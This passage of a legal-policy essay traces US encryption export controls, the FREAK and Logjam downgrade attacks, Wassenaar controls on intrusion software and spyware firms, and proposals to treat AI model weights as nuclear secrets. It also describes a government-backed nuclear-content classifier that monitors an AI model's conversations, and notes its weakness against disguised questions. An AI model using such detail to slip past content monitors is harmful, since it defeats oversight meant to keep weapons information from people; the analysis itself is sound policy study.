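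The holding was narrower than its reputation suggests. The majority wrote that much software is surely not expressive, and it objected mainly to officials' unlimited discretion. A licensing system with clear criteria, deadlines and court review might have survived. Judge Thomas Nelson dissented because he thought encryption source code was basically functional. Judge Myron Bright joined the majority but found some merit in Nelson's view and suggested that the Supreme Court might take the case.

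The May 1999 opinion in *Bernstein*, often cited as having established that code is speech, is not binding precedent anywhere, though lawyers can still quote its reasoning. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion on 30 September 1999, when it granted a rehearing before a larger group of judges (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). That rehearing never took place. The government issued new rules in January 2000, and the courts eventually dismissed the case without deciding whether code is speech.

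The third case did produce a binding decision. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department told him he needed a licence for four of them. He could export a printed chapter of his textbook freely, but might need a licence for the same chapter in electronic form.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), three Sixth Circuit judges held unanimously that the First Amendment protects source code. They also held that courts should consider what the code does when deciding how far the government may regulate it, and that national security can outweigh the right to publish. The government would have to show that the harm was real and that its rule would reduce it. The judges sent the case back to the trial court to consider the new version of the encryption rules, without deciding whether the rules passed that test.

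*Junger* binds federal trial courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. The judges in all three cases accepted, or were willing to assume, that source code is speech. They disagreed about how much a court should defer to the government on national security, and the 2000 rules came out before any higher court could settle the disagreement. According to Diffie and Landau, the government was delighted to avoid a Supreme Court ruling.

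### The government gives way

The administration faced pressure from Congress as well as the courts. In 1999 a bill known as SAFE, which would have loosened the controls, passed five House committees and was on its way to a vote. That September Vice President Al Gore, who was running for President and wanted support from Silicon Valley, announced that the administration would change the rules itself. The changes gave the industry most of what the bill would have, while officials kept the power to reverse them.

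The rules of 14 January 2000 largely removed limits on key length. A company could sell a widely available "retail" product abroad after a single technical review, and could ship it if the government did not respond within 30 days. Products for large communications networks did not count as retail, and sales to foreign governments remained more restricted. These restrictions protected the NSA's access to its main targets. Anyone could post open-source encryption code on the internet after notifying the Commerce Department.

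Europe pushed the United States to loosen its rules further. In 1998 the administration had persuaded the 33 countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, COCOM's successor, to agree on the 64-bit limit. Then a report to the European Parliament described Echelon, a network that the United States and its English-speaking allies used to intercept commercial communications. European governments that had disagreed about encryption now wanted their companies to have it. In June 2000 the European Union ended its internal controls and freed exports to close partners. A month later the United States dropped its licence requirement for exports to the same countries.

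Diffie and Landau add two reasons for the change. Open-source software had no single manufacturer for officials to pressure, and programmers abroad could add encryption to it. The US military also wanted to save money by buying ordinary commercial software, which would be secure enough only if companies could sell the same product everywhere.

Encryption is still on the control list. In 2007, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce, most products could be exported anywhere except a few countries accused of supporting terrorism, once they had passed a technical review. Some network equipment, commercial source code and customised products still needed a licence for certain government customers. Since 2010 companies have been able to classify many products themselves and report them once a year. A 2021 amendment ended the annual report for most mass-market products. It also ended the notification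 requirement for published source code, unless the code uses non-standard cryptography.

### What the rules delayed

The controls did not keep strong encryption from a terrorist or foreign ministry that wanted it in the 1990s. PGP was available worldwide from 1991, anyone could buy the textbook, and hundreds of foreign products were on sale.

Diffie and Landau nevertheless think the policy worked for about forty of its fifty years, and that in its last decade it held back encryption inside the United States as well as abroad. No law restricted what Americans could use at home, but a typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. A second version for domestic customers was expensive to build, had to work with the export version, and showed foreign customers that they were getting the inferior one. Security features are hard to add to a finished product, so many companies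 designed the whole product around what they could export.

The government therefore had leverage over a few large companies whose products nearly everyone used. The U.S. Department of Commerce argued in 2001 that controls could be "very effective" because a core group of companies supplied much of the world's cryptography. The department was defending its own policy, but opponents described the same mechanism. EFF complained that the export rule had become a domestic one because software companies were reluctant to produce two versions. In its 1996 study, the government also accepted that the controls might have discouraged American companies from making general-purpose software more secure.

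This leverage was incomplete. Netscape produced two versions of its browser, with 128-bit encryption for Americans and 40-bit encryption for everyone else. A free Australian program called Fortify then let foreigners upgrade the weak version. But people had to know about Fortify and install it, and most users keep the settings their software came with. Those users mattered most to an agency sorting through huge volumes of ordinary traffic.

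The length of the delay is harder to estimate. Strong encryption could have been a standard feature of exported software from the early 1990s, and American companies could not generally ship it until 2000, so the controls may have delayed it by most of a decade. But Diffie and Landau acknowledge that demand was weak and that encryption was hard to build into communication systems. Adoption remained slow after the controls ended, and in 2014 only about three in ten pages loaded in the Firefox browser used an encrypted connection. Since the export rules cannot explain the slow adoption after 2000, they were probably not the only reason for slow progress before it.

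### FREAK and Logjam

In the 1990s, programmers built weak, export-grade encryption options into the protocol that secures web connections, so that American servers could communicate with foreign browsers. The export limit for public-key systems, which need longer keys than DES for the same strength, was 512 bits. After 2000 nobody needed these options, but many servers continued to support them.

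In March 2015, researchers in France and at Microsoft disclosed a flaw they called FREAK. An attacker on the same network as the victim could alter the browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption. The server would then send a 512-bit key, which many browsers accepted because of a bug. Breaking such a key took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing time. The NSA's website was among those vulnerable. A University of Michigan internet scan found that 36.7% of web servers with certificates that browsers trusted would accept export-grade encryption.

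Two months later an overlapping group of researchers announced a similar attack, Logjam. It exploited a flaw in the protocol itself, so even a browser without bugs was exposed. Among the million most popular websites, 8.4% of those offering secure connections were vulnerable. Most of these used the same 512-bit prime number to set up keys. After a week of calculation on that number, the researchers could break an individual connection in about a minute.

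There is no public evidence that criminals used either flaw. Some of the blame belongs to the companies and administrators who left obsolete options switched on for fifteen years. Still, the people at risk in 2015 included Americans visiting American websites, whose encryption the export rules were never meant to weaken. Browser makers fixed the flaws within months by refusing short keys, whichever side of the connection requested them.

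## Export controls on hacking and surveillance software

The researchers who disclosed FREAK and Logjam built working attacks to prove the flaws were real. Security researchers do this routinely, and many companies hire testers to break into their networks before criminals do. Spyware companies use much the same techniques in the software they sell to governments, which secretly takes over a phone, copies its messages and switches on its microphone. Any export rule for spyware therefore risks also restricting the people who find and fix the flaws that spyware depends on.

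### The Wassenaar entries of 2013

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary agreement among exporting states on which weapons and dual-use goods to control. Its common lists date from 1996. It has 42 members, including the United States, most of Europe and Russia, but not China or Israel. Members change the lists by consensus at a meeting each December, so any one of them can block a change. Each government then writes the new entries into its own export rules and decides which licences to grant.

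In December 2013 the members added two entries on surveillance, one proposed by Britain and one by France, according to IFEX, a network of free-expression groups. The French entry covers equipment that intercepts and analyses internet traffic on a large scale. It applies only to products that perform every function it lists, and it caused relatively little argument.

The British entry is about "intrusion software". To meet the definition, a program must be designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus software, or to defeat a device's protective features. It must also either copy or change data on the device, or divert another program from its normal path so that that program carries out instructions from outside. Debuggers, copy-protection software and programs for tracking lost devices are exempt.

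The entry controls the equipment and software used to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology, or know-how, for developing intrusion software. It does not restrict intrusion software itself, since otherwise anyone who crossed a border with an infected laptop might need a licence. Experts involved in the negotiations told Just Security that they meant to catch commercial surveillance systems and leave alone the exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) that researchers often use.

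### Reporting a flaw to a foreign company

The United States first tried to adopt the entries in May 2015. The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposed rule, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada.

Suppose a researcher in Texas finds a flaw in a phone made in South Korea. She writes a short program that bypasses the phone's protections and opens its calculator. The program is harmless, but it meets the definition of intrusion software because it defeats a protective feature and makes the phone follow outside instructions.

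She could have emailed the program to the manufacturer without a licence, because the entry did not cover intrusion software itself. But the manufacturer's engineers would also have needed to know how the flaw worked and how she got past the protections. That explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software, a category that BIS said included "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". If she had built a tool to generate or deliver the attack, she would have needed a licence to send the tool as well. Explaining her method to a German colleague at the next desk could have been a deemed export to Germany.

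BIS could also have demanded a researcher's source code, and it planned to deny licenses by default for any item with "zero-day" capabilities. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw unknown to the manufacturer, which is the kind of flaw researchers report. The researcher could have avoided these restrictions by posting her work on a public website, because the EAR does not cover published information, but criminals would then have learned of the flaw at the same time as the manufacturer.

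The proposal also covered commercial penetration-testing products, which companies use to attack their own networks. Makers had been exporting many of these products under an exception for encryption items, which the rule would have taken away. BIS expected to soften the effect by issuing broad licences, but said in the proposal that it did not know what the rule's impact would be.

### Three objections and a renegotiation

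BIS received almost 300 comments, which the Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021) later summarised. Many commenters objected that the entries were too broad and described the intended targets inaccurately. They also said that the licensing burden on legitimate business would be heavy and that the control on know-how could cripple security research.

Officials published 32 questions and answers to respond to the critics, but these provoked more objections. In 2016 Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker told the industry that the United States would not adopt the intrusion software controls, according to *Cyber surveillance export control reform in the United States*. She also promised to seek their complete removal from the Wassenaar list.

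The other members did not agree to that, but in December 2017 they accepted three changes. They changed the wording about operating and communicating with intrusion software to "command and control", which better describes the console an operator uses to direct spyware on other people's phones. They exempted ordinary software updates. Most importantly for researchers, they exempted know-how exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response".

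Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, or analysing it with them, in order to resolve it. The Texan researcher can now explain her attack to the Korean manufacturer without a licence, but the exemption would not cover selling the same explanation to a broker who supplies spyware companies. The revised entry therefore depends on the recipient and the purpose, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention does.

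The United States published its own version in October 2021, and it took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the Wassenaar decision. It created a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, under which companies can send controlled tools to most countries without applying to BIS or filing any paperwork. The exception does not cover:

- exports to a few heavily sanctioned countries;
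- most exports to government users in a longer list of countries, which includes China and Russia;
- exports to private users in China, Russia and some other countries, although banks, insurers, hospitals and subsidiaries of US companies can still receive most of the tools, and anyone there can receive them for vulnerability disclosure or incident response;
- any export where the seller knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item on a computer system without its owner's permission.

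BIS expected the rule to produce only about 170 extra licence applications a year. That is good for security companies, but it means BIS will examine few sales in advance. For the rest, the government relies on sellers to know their customers.

Even an honest seller cannot control what happens to a tool after selling it. Criminals have used pirated copies of Cobalt Strike, a commercial penetration-testing product, for years. Metasploit, a free toolkit for the same purpose, is open source, so the rule's exclusion for published information exempts it. A stricter rule would probably have hindered defenders more than attackers, because attackers do not apply for licences.

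### Hacking Team's licence

Europe adopted the entries sooner. Hacking Team, a company in Milan, sold governments software that could read everything on a device and control its camera. In March 2014 the campaign group Privacy International asked the Italian government to require licences for all the company's exports. The group cited evidence from Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, that Sudan, Saudi Arabia and Egypt were using the software.

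The ministry agreed and used a catch-all control to require a separate licence for every sale. According to Privacy International's *Hacking Team's Global License Revoked by Italian Export Authorities*, the company turned to its contacts in the government and the security agencies and warned that the measure could destroy it. The European Union's version of the Wassenaar entries took effect in January 2015. That April the ministry gave Hacking Team a global authorisation that let it export freely as long as it reported the destinations. So the company had more freedom once its product was on the control list than under the catch-all.

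That summer someone broke into Hacking Team's systems and published its internal files, including its customer list. The leak had no apparent effect on the licence. The government did not revoke the global authorisation until spring 2016, and gave no public reason. Many people linked the decision to the murder in Cairo of Giulio Regeni, an Italian graduate student, which had damaged Italy's relations with Egypt.

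Hacking Team had to start applying separately for sales to 46 countries, according to an Italian newspaper report cited in *Italy's Hacking Team has license to sell abroad curbed* (2016). Its spokesman expected to get the approvals. Sales within the European Union still needed no licence. The company now operates as Memento Labs.

### NSO Group on the Entity List

NSO Group, an Israeli company, makes Pegasus, which can infect a phone without its owner tapping on anything. Israel's Defence Ministry approved NSO's exports under the country's own licensing system, so licensing did not prevent the sales that made the company notorious. The government may even have seen those sales as useful diplomacy.

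Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021) describes how BIS put NSO and a second Israeli spyware company, Candiru, on its Entity List in November 2021, with a presumption that it would refuse licences. The Entity List names foreign organisations that cannot receive items covered by the EAR without a licence. Listing restricts what a spyware company can buy from Americans but does not directly affect its sales to other governments. SC Media's *US lawmakers ask government to ban 3 hack-for-hire firms* (2026) gives software licences and cloud services as examples of what a listed company loses.

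The listing did hurt NSO. Within weeks the credit rating agency Moody's warned that the company might default on about $500 million of debt. In 2022 the American defence contractor L3Harris dropped plans to buy NSO's technology after the White House objected. The listing did not bar lenders or buyers from dealing with NSO, so they presumably took it as a sign that harsher measures would follow.

The listing did not put NSO out of business. The company was still on the list in June 2026, and governments were still using Pegasus. Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) found that someone had used it that year to hack the phone of Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade and a supporter of Serbia's student protests. *Pegasus, NoviSpy variant spyware found on devices of Serbian activists* (Starks, 2026) reported in September that this was the first Pegasus infection of 2026 that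 the group had confirmed from traces on a phone. One confirmed case in eight months might mean that Pegasus has become less common or harder to detect. Citizen Lab can only examine phones whose owners come forward.

### New names and new investors

A company can also respond to restrictions by changing its name or moving. In *Mythical Beasts*, a study for the Atlantic Council, Graham, Roberts and Bansal (2025) traced 561 companies, investors and individuals in the spyware trade across 46 countries between 1992 and 2024. They found that firms repeatedly changed names, restructured and moved between jurisdictions, and that founders often started new firms. In *After Pegasus Was Blacklisted, Its CEO Swore Off Spyware*, Gee (2024) reported that NSO's former chief executive, Shalev Hulio, was working with old colleagues in several new cybersecurity ventures by 2024.

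Resellers make sales harder to trace. Graham and her co-authors identified ten in Mexico alone, some of which apparently wrote misleading contracts that hid both the product and NSO's part in the sale. Much of what is known about such firms comes from leaks, including the Hacking Team leak, so there are probably other resellers.

The United States used a stronger measure against Intellexa, which sells spyware called Predator. In March 2024 the Treasury sanctioned its founder, Tal Dilian, along with one of his colleagues and five related companies registered in Greece, Ireland, Hungary and North Macedonia. Sanctions freeze any assets the target has in the United States and forbid Americans almost all dealings with it, including investment. But the Treasury has to name each person and company, and it can later remove them, as it did in December 2025 with three people connected with Intellexa.

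An Entity List entry does not stop Americans from investing in the listed company. Early in 2025 the American firm Integrity Partners invested in Candiru, which had been listed for more than three years. Graham and colleagues call this "a critical enforcement gap". They found that the number of American investors in their sample rose from 11 to 31 in 2024, making the United States the largest source of investors. In October 2025 NSO confirmed that American investors had bought control of it.

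Lawfare's *Good News* argues, more hopefully, that American investment gives the US government more control over the industry. The history of encryption partly supports this, since the government had the most influence over companies that needed its approval. But investment gives the government leverage only if it is willing to threaten that investment, and so far it has mostly not interfered with such deals.

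### WhatsApp's lawsuit

Companies can also sue when the spyware attacks their products. WhatsApp, the messaging service owned by Meta, sued NSO in California in 2019 over attacks on about 1,400 users. In 2025 a jury awarded it $167 million in punitive damages. Judge Phyllis Hamilton cut this to $4 million that October but permanently banned NSO from targeting WhatsApp, according to Kovacs (2025), in *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*.

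In June 2026 Meta asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt, alleging that the company had tried to trick users into tapping malicious links, according to The Straits Times' *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (2026). A Meta engineer testified that he had found 23 new accounts with technical signs of NSO testing. Meta did not want to give details of how he recognised them, because spyware companies could use those details to avoid detection.

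Hamilton refused the request in October, ruling that WhatsApp had not provided "clear and convincing evidence". She wrote that WhatsApp had taken "a calculated risk" by limiting the detail it provided (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). Apple dropped its own case against NSO in 2024 because continuing might have exposed its security information. Both companies faced a problem like the government's in the *Progressive* case, where proving the harm in court meant revealing part of the secret.

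### Which measures hurt the companies

Licensing could have been the most powerful of these measures, because a government can stop a sale before anyone's phone is infected. Hacking Team evidently feared case-by-case licences. But the exporting country makes the decision, and its security agencies may be customers of the seller, while its diplomats may want to please the buyer. Italy loosened its control under pressure from Hacking Team, and Israel approved NSO's sales.

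Entity listings and sanctions let a country act against a foreign company without the agreement of the country it exports from. NSO's debt troubles are the best evidence that a listing can do serious damage, although the company survived and found new owners. Listings can also reach businesses that export licensing misses, such as companies that do the hacking themselves and hand over stolen emails without having to export any intrusion software. In September 2026 three members of Congress asked the Commerce Department to list three Indian companies that they accused of hacking Americans for paying clients.

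Sherman (2026) argues in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that export controls have historically worked far worse on digital goods than on physical goods. Controls on spyware have also worked poorly, but only partly because software is easy to copy. NSO and Hacking Team sold their main products openly to governments, often with an export licence, and their customers needed continuing support.

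The amount of support NSO gives customers after a sale is in dispute. In December 2026 Polish prosecutors charged nine people over the previous government's use of Pegasus, and Prime Minister Donald Tusk alleged that NSO had "full access" to the data Pegasus collected. NSO has long denied having such access. Amnesty International told Starks (2026, *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*) that NSO's internal documents show it running the delivery infrastructure and monitoring customers' systems. If that is right, NSO could cut off an abusive customer after the sale, and a government with power over NSO could order it to do so.

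## Proposals to treat AI models as secrets, and the First Amendment

A government that licenses spyware decides which foreign customers may have it. Secrecy law can go further and forbid people to share information with anyone, at home or abroad, even for free. Zhang and Henderson of Princeton argue that the born-secret rule in the US Atomic Energy Act may already apply to some AI models.

### Can a model be born secret?

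Zhang and Henderson argue that a model may be communicating Restricted Data if it tells a user how to build a nuclear bomb. This would be true even if the model had drawn only on public sources, because the government argued in the *Progressive* case that a new combination of public facts can be secret. The Energy Secretary or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena the developer to examine what the model produces. Zhang and Henderson see "a high chance" of liability.

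That seems too confident, because it relies on one trial judge's preliminary ruling from 1979, in a case where the writer had chosen every fact in his article and knew what he was telling people. An AI company doesn't read its model's answers before its customers do. A court might still hold the company responsible because it built the system and sells the answers, or it might decide that a company cannot knowingly communicate a secret it has never seen.

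Zhang and Henderson suggest that an open-weight model might itself be born secret if the public can retrieve nuclear information from it. The secret might be all of the model's weights or only those responsible for that information. They think only the model's answers might be secret if the developer could stop it from giving the information out.

The statute gives little support to that distinction. It defines Restricted Data as "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons and a few related subjects. A blueprint that meets this definition is Restricted Data whether it is locked in a safe or posted on a noticeboard. If weights that contain a bomb design are Restricted Data when anyone can download them, they should also be Restricted Data on the company's own servers, even if the company uses a filter to avoid passing the data on.

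It is also unclear whether weights are "data" about weapons. The Act does not define the word. A model can memorise passages of its training text and reproduce them almost exactly. Its weights then resemble a compressed document, which nobody can read directly but which still contains the text. The comparison fails if the model works out its answer from general physics. The young physicists in the Nth Country Experiment designed a bomb from open literature, but nobody would say their education was Restricted Data before they began. A rule based on what a model could work out would cover any sufficiently capable model, whatever its training text. Officials could not tell from the weights whether an answer was memorised or worked out. They would have to test the model with prompts, and the result would depend on the tester's skill.

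Prosecutors may have an easier route through the Act's criminal provision, which also covers any document, plan, "model" or information "involving or incorporating Restricted Data". Congress had physical models in mind, but a file of weights could plausibly incorporate a text the AI model has memorised. The argument is weaker for information the model could derive but has not yet derived.

The government would also have to prove that the developer had the intent or "reason to believe" that the Act requires. Zhang and Henderson point out that AI companies have publicly predicted the danger. In October 2024 Anthropic wrote that it was "substantially closer" to models that pose real cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. But a general warning is poor evidence that a company knew a particular file contained a particular secret. Treating it as proof would also penalise companies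 that test their models and publish the results, and protect those that don't test. The government would have a much stronger case against a developer that released its weights after a government test had shown the model giving out weapons data.

If the Act does apply to models, it might override some state laws. A 2024 California bill, which the governor vetoed, would have made developers liable if their models helped cause mass deaths with nuclear or other weapons. Zhang and Henderson think federal law might already leave no room for state law on the nuclear part. However, in 1984 the Supreme Court held that federal control of nuclear safety did not rule out punitive damages under state law against the operator of a plutonium plant.

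Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish thresholds for when a model raises these questions, because informal talks can work for a handful of big laboratories but not for smaller developers. They also doubt that secrecy is the right tool if ordinary people can use AI to reconstruct nuclear secrets, and suggest focusing more on later steps, such as acquiring uranium or plutonium.

### Classifying research

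The Atomic Energy Act can restrict only nuclear information. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) consider a law that would let agencies classify AI research, including work by private companies and universities. They compare chips to fissile material and better algorithms to nuclear science. A more efficient training method lets a rival or a terrorist group do more with the same chips, so restricting hardware becomes less useful as such methods spread.

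Mark and Scher say that no agency has this power. In 2022 the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide a question of major economic or political importance, and they have no doubt that general regulation of AI qualifies. They also accept that AI secrets would be harder to keep than nuclear ones. A researcher may need only computers to use a leaked algorithm, whereas someone who learned how a bomb worked still needed fissile material to build one.

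Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI start-ups, has said that the Biden administration was considering something like this. In a December 2024 interview with the journalist Bari Weiss, he described meetings earlier that year at which officials discouraged him from funding AI start-ups. He said that when he objected that the mathematics behind AI was taught everywhere, they replied that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same with mathematics. Andreessen did not name the officials. He was supporting Donald Trump by then and had a financial interest in light regulation, so his account needs corroboration. The administration left office without announcing any such policy. The history in the account is also only partly right, because Congress made most reactor physics secret in 1946 but the Atomic Energy Commission released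 mathematics as a whole field two years later.

### A Manhattan Project for AI

Others want the government to build the most advanced models itself. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at almost any mental task. Supporters argue that private companies could not protect such a valuable system from foreign spies.

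AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) examined what that protection would take. Researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, have defined five levels of security for AI models. The highest is meant to stop attackers with 1,000 or more staff, who might spend years recruiting insiders and tampering with hardware at the same time. To keep them out, the project would need guarded data centres with no outside connections, and checks on where their components came from.

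Staffing would be difficult. By one count, nearly half of top AI researchers took their first degree in China, and many of them might not pass a background check. Engineers who did pass could refuse to live in isolation and join a start-up instead. Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, replies that the strictest rules would apply only to the small groups working directly on the most advanced models. Most staff never need to read the weights.

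Ownership would be another obstacle. The wartime government paid for the laboratories and required staff to sign over their inventions, whereas private companies own today's leading models. The government could offer contracts, as the Commission did with the fusion company KMS, or take the models and pay for them. Contracts would be quicker if the companies were willing to sign them.

Those companies also have customers, and according to Nevo, there is no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that nobody can extract sensitive information, including the weights. Researchers have already recovered parts of an OpenAI model by sending it queries. A secret project might therefore have to keep its best model offline and give up the income from selling it. Congress faced a similar choice in 1954, when it opened nuclear power to private industry. The National Interest (2025)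 takes that revision as a model for AI and argues that the United States needs clear central rules that encourage commercial development, while supporters of classification draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same law.

Foreign rivals would keep working on AI even if American research were secret. Secrecy could protect methods that only American laboratories know, but it would also stop Americans from building on one another's results while foreign researchers published theirs. The Commission faced this problem with reactors in the 1950s.

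### The nuclear-content classifier

Nuclear secrecy already affects AI models through voluntary cooperation. An AI company cannot easily check whether its model reveals nuclear weapons secrets, because its staff don't know the secrets and officials may not tell them. In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that maintains the US nuclear arsenal, began testing whether Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet would reveal them. Anthropic believed this was the first use of an advanced model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

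After a year of testing, the agency gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that a conversation might be about developing weapons. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to be shared with the company, so it presumably left out the most sensitive details. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations about nuclear topics into worrying and harmless ones. To test the classifier without exposing users' conversations or government secrets, the company generated artificial prompts, and the agency checked the labels.

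In that test the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons questions, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Since every error was a missed weapons question, about 73% of the prompts (3.8 divided by 5.2) were weapons questions. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* put the total at more than 300, which would leave only about 80 harmless prompts. That is too few to rule out a significant rate of false alarms, because a classifier that wrongly flagged 2% of harmless conversations would still have about a one in five chance of flagging none of the 80.

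Real users ask very few questions about weapons. If 10 of 100,000 conversations about nuclear topics were dangerous, a classifier that caught nine or ten of them with a 2% false alarm rate would also flag about 2,000 harmless ones.

Anthropic announced in August 2025 that it was running the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic. When news from the Middle East led people to ask about nuclear weapons, the classifier wrongly flagged some of their conversations. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as discussion of current events. The classifier also caught deliberately alarming test prompts from Anthropic staff who didn't know it was running, but this is weak evidence that it would catch a user who disguises the purpose of a question. Anthropic wrote that the classifier performed well in real use but gave no error rates for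 live traffic.

The company offered to share its approach with other developers, who could choose whether to use it. A developer cannot make people run such a classifier on a model they have downloaded. The cooperation also depended on good relations with the government. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to drop its limits on military use. At the time, Claude was available to staff across the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reported that by March the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with the company and uses of its technology.

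### Content-based and content-neutral rules

If the government made such restrictions compulsory, developers could challenge them under the First Amendment. A court would first ask whether they restricted speech, and then whether they were content-based, meaning that they depended on the subject or message of the speech. A content-based rule usually has to pass strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A content-neutral rule, such as a limit on noise, only has to be substantially related to an important interest and leave people other ways to communicate.

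A ban on answering questions about bomb design is content-based. A licence requirement for every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power appears content-neutral, but may not be if officials decide each application based on what the model writes. Mark and Scher think a licensing scheme would probably include both kinds of rules.

They expect the classification of research to be the hardest restriction to defend in court. An order forbidding a scientist to publish would be a prior restraint, and the government would have to prove that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. In 2025, they did not think anyone had yet demonstrated destruction by AI that would meet this standard. Licensing would be easier to defend if the law included the safeguards that the encryption rules lacked in Daniel Bernstein's case, such as clear criteria and quick decisions.

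The regulator could also be too slow. A new rule can require two White House reviews of up to 90 days each and at least a month of public comment. Approval to collect information from companies can take more than six months. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt an AI agency from much of this procedure.

They also think content-based rules could survive, citing the Supreme Court's *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The Court upheld a ban on teaching peaceful dispute resolution to two designated terrorist groups, without requiring proof that either was about to attack the United States. But that law applied to people working with a known terrorist organisation, unlike a developer that publishes weights for everyone, and the Court stressed that it did not restrict independent advocacy.

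### Are weights speech?

Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms for training and running a model, but not its weights. Engineers write algorithms as readable code and discuss them with colleagues. Weights are huge collections of numbers that nobody reads, so the paper compares them to object code. It relies on *Bernstein* for this comparison, but the case is weak support because the ruling concerned source code and the court later withdrew it.

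On the other side, there is a reasonable case that restricting a model is more like restricting a printing press than a weapon. Researchers publish weights so that others can check their results, and they study and modify the files. Models are also built to produce text that people read and use in their own writing. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special state tax on newspapers' ink and paper because it burdened the press, even though ink itself expresses nothing. The Court has also recognised a right to receive speech, including foreign propaganda.

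Courts have often avoided the choice by upholding software rules aimed at what a program does. In 2001 the Second Circuit upheld an order barring a magazine's website from posting a program that unlocked DVDs, although it accepted that code is partly speech. A year earlier it had denied First Amendment protection to trading software whose makers told customers to follow its buy and sell signals mechanically. An AI model that controls laboratory robots may be fairly close to the trading software, but a chatbot's essay on history is nothing like it.

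### Gun files and public lectures

The nearest precedent for published model weights may be a dispute over 3D-printed guns. In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group founded by Cody Wilson, posted files for printing a pistol. People downloaded them about 100,000 times within days. The State Department told the group to take the files down because posting them might have required an arms export licence. The group complied, but copies remained on file-sharing sites.

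Defense Distributed sued in 2015. The trial judge was willing to treat the files as speech, but found the export rules content-neutral because they were meant to keep weapons technology from foreigners, regardless of any opinion the files might express. He refused to suspend the rules while the case continued. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit upheld that refusal, two to one, without deciding the free speech question. The majority reasoned that leaving the rules in force would harm the group only temporarily, whereas nobody could recall the files once they were published, even if the government later won.

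The same year, the Second Circuit reached a similar result in *Stagg P.C. v. U.S. Department of State*. Stagg, a New York law firm, wanted to give public talks using already public technical information on arms. It feared that the government would use reasoning like that in the *Progressive* case to require a licence for the compilation. The court upheld the denial of an injunction because granting one might harm national security, again without deciding whether the licence rule was constitutional. The Supreme Court declined to hear either case.

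In 2018 the Trump administration settled the gun dispute by agreeing to let the group publish its files, but several states sued and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the change. The Commerce Department later took over most of these controls and wrote the rule that can require a licence for files ready to load into a 3D printer, even after they are published. Congress or the department could write a similar rule for published model weights.

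A government defending that exception could argue that weights are a working tool and that a mistaken release cannot be undone. Developers could still publish papers and source code, and offer the model through an API. The developers' best answer is that weights have far more lawful uses than a gun file. A pistol file is only good for making a pistol, but the same weights can translate a poem or debug a program, so a ban would burden a great deal of harmless speech to prevent a few dangerous answers. That argument is strongest against a rule covering all large models, and much weaker if the government can show that a particular model provides serious help with weapons that is unavailable elsewhere.

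## The 2025 US rule on exporting model weights

The first US export control on model weights did not cover published weights, so it largely avoided the free speech problem. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, in the last week of the Biden administration. Most of it concerned chips, but it also added an entry to the Commerce Control List, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models (those whose weights are unpublished).

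BIS chose weights because they are the hardest part of a model to reproduce. A model's design is often public, or a competitor can work it out, but producing the weights takes thousands of advanced chips and several months. Without the weights, the program's output is meaningless. BIS also thought that a single leak could permanently give a terrorist group the model's full abilities.

### Counting to 10²⁶

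The entry covered a model if its developer had used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it. An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. For an ordinary language model, the total is roughly:

6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers a model learns, and tokens are the fragments of words it is trained on. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more per parameter. A model with 10¹² (one trillion) parameters therefore reaches the threshold after about 1.7 × 10¹³ (17 trillion) tokens. If 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the training would take nearly five months.

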